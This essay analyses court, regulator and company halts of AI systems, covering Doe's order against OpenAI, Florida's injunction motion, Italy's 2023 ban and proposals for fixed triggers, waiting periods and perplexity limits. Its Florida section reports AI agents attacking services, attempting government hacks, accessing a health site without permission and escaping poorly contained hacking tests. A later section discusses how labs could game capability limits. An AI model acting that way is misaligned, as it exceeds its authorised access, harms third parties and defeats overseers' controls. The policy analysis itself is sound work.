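The man whose ChatGPT access the court ordered OpenAI to cut off wasn't a party to the case, and the judge didn't hear from him. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh asks whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way. Volokh accepts that OpenAI could have banned the man on its own, and that an emergency order might be justified for someone this dangerous, but he thinks the procedure raises serious First Amendment concerns.

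Those concerns are real, but the formula still clearly favors locking the account. Let the man's loss from three weeks without ChatGPT be 1 and the harm of a violent attack be 10,000. Suppose that, if Doe's case is sound, restoring the man's access would raise the chance of an attack before the hearing by one percentage point. Then H is 100, C is 1, and the threshold is about 1%.

OpenAI had already suspended the account. It said it did this on April 8, as soon as it heard of the situation. An order could still matter because the company had restored this account once before. If there was a 20% chance that it would do so again before May 6, the order would prevent only a fifth as much expected harm. The expected burden on the user would also fall to a fifth, because he loses nothing from the order if he would stay suspended anyway. H falls to 20 and C to 0.2, so the threshold remains about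 1%, and a voluntary halt makes an official one less important but no harder to justify.

The order to hand over the logs deserved more hesitation than the suspension did. Kahn could lift the suspension on May 6, but nobody can make Doe's lawyers forget what they have read in another person's private chats. The logs might have contained threats Doe urgently needed to know about. A neutral person could have searched them for threats first, though that would have taken time.

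The judge could act within days because Doe separated her urgent problem from her larger complaint. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, she also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from offering therapy or diagnosing identifiable people, and to require safeguards against reinforcing delusions. She left those changes, which would affect everyone who uses ChatGPT, for the final judgment.

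### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida asked for far more at the interim stage. On June 1, 2026, the state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state trial court in central Florida (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The case then went to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back because the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

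On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes requests that OpenAI:

- develop no new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
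- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- make ChatGPT less human in manner, for instance in its use of "I", and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

#### The evidence and the mast

Much of the state's evidence concerns OpenAI's agents. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health site. It also relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the incidents vary in severity, and that most of those investigated so far aren't known to have caused real-world harm. The total also covers more than one company, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI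 is by itself.

In the part of its case about children, Florida alleges violations of the federal children's privacy law. It also quotes the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, on its researchers' first reaction when they tested how ChatGPT treats minors: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The researchers posed as 13-year-olds in 2025 and classified more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 answers as dangerous. This evidence is specific, and others could repeat the test, but it predates the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025. The court would need a newer test to judge what ChatGPT does now.

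Florida's most unusual argument is that OpenAI agrees with it. AI executives, including Altman, had called for a slowdown that month, and OpenAI had just paused training its most capable models. Florida wrote in its motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request.

Altman's statements are useful evidence about danger, since a chief executive has little reason to exaggerate the risks of the company's own product to a judge. They are much weaker evidence that an order against OpenAI alone would be harmless, because a company can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still expect to lose badly if it alone has to. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made a similar point in response, saying the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

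As with OpenAI's suspension of the stalker's account, an order would prevent little harm and impose little burden if the company would keep its own pause in place anyway. The state would still gain something, because OpenAI could no longer decide alone when its safeguards were good enough.

No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

#### Five requests, different answers

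A judge can grant some of the requests in Florida's motion and refuse others, so the table applies the error-cost formula to each request separately. In the formula, p is the chance that the state would win that order at trial, H is the harm of wrongly refusing it before trial, and C is the harm of wrongly granting it before trial. All the figures are assumptions on a common scale, and a judge with the full record might choose very different ones.

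| Request | H | C | Threshold | Assumed p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent guardrails | 50 | 50 | 50% | 10% | Refuse |
| No minors on ChatGPT | 30 | 20 | 40% | 25% | Refuse |
| No data from under-13s without consent | 10 | 2 | 17% | 40% | Grant |
| No misleading safety claims | 8 | 2 | 20% | 50% | Grant |
| Less human manner | 10 | 20 | 67% | 15% | Refuse |

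**New models.** The assumed p is low mostly because the requested remedy doesn't match the main claim. If OpenAI deceived Floridians about ChatGPT's safety, the natural remedy is an order to stop deceiving them. The nuisance and negligence claims could support a broader order, but the state would have to show that future models, which OpenAI mostly develops elsewhere, will harm people in Florida. C is high because rivals could keep developing their own models. "Independent safety guardrails" is also too vague unless the order specifies who approves the guardrails and what they must do.

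This is the least stable result in the table. If H is 500 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 9% and the judge should grant the order, even with a 90% chance that Florida would lose on this point. The 10% is the chance that Florida law entitles the state to this order, not the chance that OpenAI's next model is unsafe. If OpenAI's board put the chance that the model is unsafe at 40%, it could rightly pause on the same evidence that should lead a Florida judge to refuse the order.

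**Minors.** A ban would protect some vulnerable teenagers, but it would take a study tool from many others, and some would switch to chatbots with weaker protections. A narrower order would do less expected harm. Suppose OpenAI had to get a parent's approval for each minor's account, and this rule would prevent two-thirds of the harm but cause a harm of 3 if it proved wrongful. With p at 25%, the expected harm is 7.5 for doing nothing, 15 for the full ban, and 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75 for the parental rule.

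OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so it can hardly claim that an order to stop collecting their data would do it much harm. The main burden would be checking ages, which would inconvenience adults too. The probability that the request would succeed on the merits (p) is below 50% because the federal children's privacy law generally applies only to services aimed at children or to companies that know a user is under 13, and OpenAI would deny both.

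An order to stop making misleading safety claims would do little harm if wrongly granted, provided it listed particular statements, because nobody is entitled to mislead customers. An order against "misrepresenting safety" in general would be riskier. OpenAI might stop publishing true information about its tests because it couldn't tell which statements a judge would later find misleading.

Making ChatGPT talk less like a human would affect every user in order to protect those its present style harms. It would also require OpenAI to build something new, which courts are usually more reluctant to order before trial. The request to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations is easier to justify, because few users would miss that behavior.

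Florida judges use a four-part test instead of this formula. The plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success, irreparable harm, no adequate remedy in damages, and a public interest in the order. Florida appeals courts have often presumed irreparable harm when a public body enforces the law, so the merits would probably matter most. The data request would then fail because its assumed chance of success is only 40%, even though it is fairly well founded and would impose little burden.

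OpenAI could also object that the state waited almost four months after suing to file the motion. The state has a good answer about the agents, because most of those incidents became public after June. Its answer about children is weaker, because their use of ChatGPT was already a main subject of the complaint, although the case did spend part of the summer in federal court.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

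On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The ban, issued under Article 58 of the GDPR, took effect immediately. The Garante didn't need a judge's approval and didn't hear from OpenAI first. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

The Garante gave four main grounds:

- OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data.
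- It seemed to have no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's terms required them to be at least 13.

Ten days before the order, a bug had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

The breaches the Garante alleged were plausible, but they were weak reasons for an emergency ban. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and stopping the service couldn't undo the collection of training data. The ban did protect Italians from new collection and kept children off the service for a while, but the Garante's short order didn't explain why those four weeks were so dangerous or consider what users would lose.

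#### Conditions that somebody could check

On April 11, the Garante told OpenAI how to get the ban lifted. By April 30, the company had to publish a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, let them have false information corrected or deleted, choose a different legal basis for the training, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until May 31 to propose a proper age verification system, which had to be running by the end of September.

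ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after it went offline. That same week, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their chats out of training. An outsider could check most of the conditions by opening the website. Giving age verification a later deadline was also sensible, because waiting for it would have kept the service offline for months.

The conditions were easy to meet partly because they left the hardest questions for later. A button for objecting to training doesn't make the original training lawful, and a correction form doesn't stop a model from inventing facts. The halt worked mainly by putting pressure on OpenAI, which made changes in a month that it might otherwise have disputed for years. That is closer to Bray's idea of a preview that prompts a settlement than to preserving an option. A regulator can achieve a lot this way, but it can do so even with a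 weak case, because the company may give in just to get back online.

#### A final review that settled little

The investigation continued long after the halt. In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and hadn't been open enough with users. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy in the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

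The halt looks justified if the Garante's own decision counts as the final review, but it may look wrongful if the court's ruling does. A court can, however, annul a fine for reasons unrelated to whether the company broke the rules. ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years by the time the court ruled, so the ruling made no practical difference to the ban.

The harm from the halt is somewhat easier to study. Judging by OpenAI's statement, its Italian revenue was less than €1 million, so the company can't have lost much in sales. Users may have lost more. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the activity of programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. They first reported that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people there used tools that disguise their location.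 In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, they found that experienced users got less routine work done, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

Both results suggest that the disruption was brief, partly because some users evaded the ban, though evasion also reduces the benefit of a halt. Neither result is a reliable estimate of the harm a halt would cause, since coding is only one use of ChatGPT and people depend on it much more now.

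### Which test would have changed the result

The next table gives estimates of how each request would fare under four tests. The Italy row is worked out as if the Garante had needed to ask a court. The Amazon row is based on the Ninth Circuit's later ruling on the law, and the Florida rows use the assumed figures above.

| Request | Sequential test | Serious questions test | English approach | Error-cost formula |
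|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: keep the agent out of the store | Refuse | Refuse | Possibly grant | Refuse |
| Doe: lock one account | Uncertain | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Florida: no new models without guardrails | Refuse | Refuse | Probably refuse | Depends on H |
| Florida: no data from under-13s without consent | Refuse | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Italy: stop processing Italians' data | Probably refuse | Probably refuse | Uncertain | Depends on H |

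The choice of test matters most for Doe's request and the one about children's data. In both, the plaintiff has a serious but unproved claim, and the order would impose little burden. Before giving any weight to the risk to Doe's life, a federal judge in Virginia would have had to decide whether she was *likely* to prove that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. That question is difficult and has almost no precedent. Kahn could give the risk great weight from the start.

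In *Amazon*, the two courts disagreed about what a statute meant, and combining the factors differently would not have resolved that. The Ninth Circuit described its serious questions test and still ruled against Amazon. It could have said that a question with "little to no existing caselaw" was at least serious, but Amazon would then have had to show that the hardships tipped sharply in its favor, and its evidence of harm was too weak.

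England is the exception because a judge there shouldn't try to settle difficult questions of law at the interim stage. Amazon's claim wasn't frivolous, its lost goodwill would be hard to measure, and it could easily afford to compensate Perplexity later. An English judge might therefore have kept the Assistant out of the store until trial. If the Ninth Circuit is right about the law, that halt would have been wrongful, and Amazon would have gotten it partly because of its wealth. However, English judges can settle a legal question at the interim hearing if it can be resolved quickly, and they sometimes do.

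A stricter version of the serious questions test, which requires evidence of a specific fault, would not change the result for Doe or Amazon. Doe could point to an account that OpenAI had flagged and then restored. Amazon relied on risks that its own expert reportedly couldn't fully reproduce. The stricter test would make the data request harder to win, because Florida would need evidence that OpenAI collects data from children it knows are under 13.

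It would also show Florida how to improve its largest request. The best evidence in the motion concerns what happened when OpenAI ran hacking tests with poor containment, and an order could bar such tests until an outside evaluator has tried and failed to break out of the test environment. If the state's chance of winning that order is 15%, H is 20 and C is 1, the threshold is about 5% and the judge should grant it. Unlike the result for the request about new models, this one doesn't depend on a guess about catastrophe, since the order would still be worthwhile if H were only 6.

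## Replacing case-by-case judgment with fixed triggers and waiting periods

Weighing the harms of each requested halt takes time and expert evidence, and two careful judges can still disagree. A legislature or company can instead decide in advance that certain events, such as a model passing a particular test, will automatically stop a system.

The law professor Louis Kaplow analyzed this kind of choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, defines what is forbidden before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the question first, but much less to apply. Rules therefore make the most sense where the same situation comes up often.

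By that reasoning, fixed triggers suit ordinary AI agents better than frontier models. Thousands of businesses run similar agents, so a rule like "suspend any agent that deletes a backup without permission" could apply many times. New frontier models are rarer, and each can do things its predecessors couldn't, so a rule written for earlier models may not suit them. Even the backup rule would suspend an agent that rightly deleted an infected backup in an emergency, and it would miss one that corrupted backups without deleting them. Kaplow points out that a rule can make as many distinctions as a standard, but only if its drafters think of them beforehand.

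Rules are also harder to bend. An executive deciding whether a model is "safe enough" to launch may have customers waiting and a rival about to launch its own. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. If the company has published a specific trigger, outsiders can at least see when the company ignores it.

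### One error-cost judgment for a whole class

A fixed trigger applies the error-cost formula once, to the whole group of systems that set it off. Suppose 100 agents a year fail a certain security test, and 15 of them are unsafe. As in an earlier example, a wrongful continuation causes a loss of 90 and a wrongful halt causes a loss of 10, so the threshold probability for halting is 10%. Letting all 100 run causes a loss of 15 × 90, or 1,350. Halting them all causes a loss of 85 × 10, or 850, so the trigger is better than doing nothing.

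But the average can hide a group that shouldn't be in the class. Suppose 40 of the failures come from agents built on one older model, and only one of them is unsafe. Halting that group causes a loss of 390 and letting it run causes a loss of 90, so exempting it would avoid a loss of 300.

The pass mark should depend on how likely the agents that only just fail are to be unsafe. Ideally, an agent right at the pass mark would have about a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the agents that only just fail have a 3% chance, the test is too strict, even though the average for all failures is 15%.

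### How companies have set their triggers

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, including filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the weights. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had this ability, though it hadn't established that it did. OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risks when it launched ChatGPT agent that July.

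A "can't rule it out" trigger puts the burden of proof on the developer, because doubt alone sets it off. This was reasonable when the consequence was filters that most customers would never notice, but it would be much harder to defend if the consequence were taking the model offline, since such doubt is likely to surround every very capable model.

Anthropic's policy also used to commit the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 and promised regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment that alarmed people. In November, the Center for AI Safety,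 a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and listed the February decision among the reasons.

Kaplan's argument is serious because a careful company that stops may lose its lead to a careless one. But that risk was just as foreseeable when Anthropic made the commitment. The episode suggests that a company's own rule constrains it only until following the rule becomes burdensome, because the company can always rewrite it.

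The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability and during the development of one with "Critical" capability. But it explicitly allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework adds a margin of safety by triggering alerts before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

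*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR had already found signs of such a speedup. Without the old pause commitments, what happens after a model crosses a threshold depends much more on the company's judgment at the time.

### The November 2026 proposals

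In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. The proposals differ in what starts a halt, who has to prove what, and what ends it.

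| Measure | What starts it | Who has to prove what | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government power to block training, internal use or release | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | Apparently the government, that the risk is unacceptable | Not specified |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may help improve later ones | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Nobody has to prove danger | The date, unless an agency extends it |
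| Anthropic's 14-day version | A model that advances the frontier | Nobody has to prove danger | The date |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | The company's own decision | Its staff, to the company's satisfaction | Enough progress by January |
| OpenAI's shared capability limits | A model reaching an agreed limit | The developer, that its safeguards are adequate | Proof of adequate safeguards |

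The blocking power is a standard, because someone has to decide case by case which risks are unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments, given how little is known about assessing these risks, but he still supports the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. The government would also need evidence that only the developer has. Amodei's other principles would help provide it by requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies with roughly an employee's access.

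The waiting period is much closer to a rule. It is meant to stop AI models from building ever better successors faster than people can follow. Nobody has to show that a new model is dangerous. The main question left is whether its capabilities are "significantly greater", which could still cause plenty of argument. A company could release three small upgrades, none of them significant alone, and never have to wait. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.

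Anthropic's six-week delay is an ordinary interim halt by a company, and no incident caused it. According to Constantin, the company wants time to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is "satisfied", just as they couldn't check whether OpenAI was "confident".

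OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to humans. The burden would be on the developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without those details, a developer can't know when to stop.

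### How much time the waits buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much these measures would slow progress. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay stops one pretraining run while the rest of the company's research continues.

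Waiting periods have a larger effect. In the model, if companies observed a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumed that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

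Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Because they used the AI Futures Project's model, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new AI model has to wait in turn, but it isn't several times longer because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

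Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that the most worrying capabilities might be six generations of Claude away. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add up to only 84 days.

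The critics are right that six weeks without pretraining is hardly a slowdown, but their figures are weaker evidence about its value as a safety measure. If Anthropic uses the time to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the next model, the delay is worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. A longer delay in which nobody learned or fixed anything would achieve less. The 14-day rule allows for such an unproductive delay because, as Anthropic has worded it, the wait ends on a set date whatever reviewers have found. The company could easily improve the rule by listing the tests a model must pass before the wait ends.

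Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Such a pause could last for years, so it would need a much stronger justification than a wait of a few weeks.

### Whether labs can game the measure

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The *loss* is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a 25% chance has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind guess among four options.

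Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it is a number and has tracked progress well while many other tests have become too easy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to limits on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that a limit based on it would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes models capable. Labs measure loss after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. A lab that reached the limit could therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems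 of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a fixed limit would miss. Among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading labs, which Ivanov isn't sure of, six months under a fixed limit would still bring about three months of progress. It could bring more, because labs would shift their efforts to whatever the limit left out.

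A lab could also manipulate the score directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could do without the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being just as useful. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe, because it is at least a concrete number. They support a perplexity limit as one measure among several, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed combining it with others. This seems sensible because a trigger that responds to either perplexity or performance on real tasks is harder to avoid, though it will also halt more safe models.

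### Who writes the trigger

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge fits the plan's repeated risk assessments and resident evaluators better than it fits the waiting period. Assessments and evaluators cost a large company relatively little but could burden a small one that is trying to catch up. A waiting period falls mainly on the company with the most advanced model and gives rivals time to close the gap, so it would hurt Anthropic for as long as Anthropic leads.

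In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticized Amodei's September essay on different grounds, asking whether the industry should police itself at all. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Sacks and Karpf want very different amounts of regulation, but both have reason to object if a company picks the measure, sets the limit and reports its own results. An agency could instead set the limit after hearing from all the labs and test the models itself.

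Amodei also wants the law to be a minimum. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complied with the law should still be liable for careless harm. This matters because every fixed trigger will miss some dangerous systems. If completing a 60-day wait protected a company from lawsuits, someone whose servers its agent was attacking on day 61 could not ask a court to stop it.

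### A short automatic halt, then a balancing test

US merger law already combines a fixed trigger with a later judgment. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a merger above a certain value must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Most mergers then go ahead. Officials with concerns can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply and so gives them a reason to comply quickly. To block the merger for longer, officials normally have to persuade a judge to grant a preliminary injunction. Nobody has to prove anything to start the wait, but the government needs a better case the longer it lasts.

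A rule for AI deployments could automatically start a two- or three-week halt when an agent enters an outside computer without permission, or when a new model far exceeds the last one that outsiders reviewed. Only the affected activity would stop. The operator would hand over its logs and test results immediately, and the halt would expire unless reviewers found that the balance of harms favored extending it.

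The earlier example with 100 agents shows why this can work better than either method alone. Suppose the full review period is six weeks, harm builds up evenly over that time, and reviewers need the first three weeks to judge each agent. They halt 80% of the unsafe agents for the remaining three weeks, but also 20% of the safe ones.

| Approach | Cost in first three weeks | Cost in last three weeks | Total |
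|---|---|---|---|
| Let every agent run | 675 | 675 | 1,350 |
| Halt every agent for six weeks | 425 | 425 | 850 |
| Let every agent run until reviewers decide | 675 | 220 | 895 |
| Halt every agent until reviewers decide | 425 | 220 | 645 |

Judging each agent while it keeps running is slightly worse than a blanket six-week halt, because the unsafe ones do so much damage before a decision. Halting them all first and then judging each one produces the smallest loss, before counting the reviewers' costs. That advantage depends on a trigger that picks out a risky enough group. If only 5 of the 100 agents were unsafe, the automatic halt would cause a loss of 475 in the first three weeks, compared with 225 from letting them run.

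The automatic stage may also reduce lock-in, because nobody has to predict the result of the review to start the halt. Reviewers could still extend halts out of habit, because that is safest for their careers. Requiring written evidence of a specific fault for every extension would make that harder.

Two kinds of system need different treatment. A hospital may have no substitute for a scheduling agent, and a three-week halt could hurt patients before any review began. The agent's operator should be able to ask for an exemption within hours, with the agent restricted in the meantime. For a model whose weights the operator plans to publish, the waiting period has to come before publication, because a trigger that responds to the first incident would be too late.

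An incident trigger, like shifting the burden of proof, gives operators a reason not to record incidents. A short halt weakens that incentive because a company may accept three weeks offline more readily than an open-ended suspension. The law could shorten the halt further for operators that report an incident themselves.

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is already close to this design, because a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He would need to add a test for the extension. Without one, a company could wait a year with no way to show that it should be allowed to proceed, or an agency under political pressure could let every wait expire. Congress could apply the same requirement of a specific fault here, and make the agency explain why the likely harm outweighs the harm from more delay.
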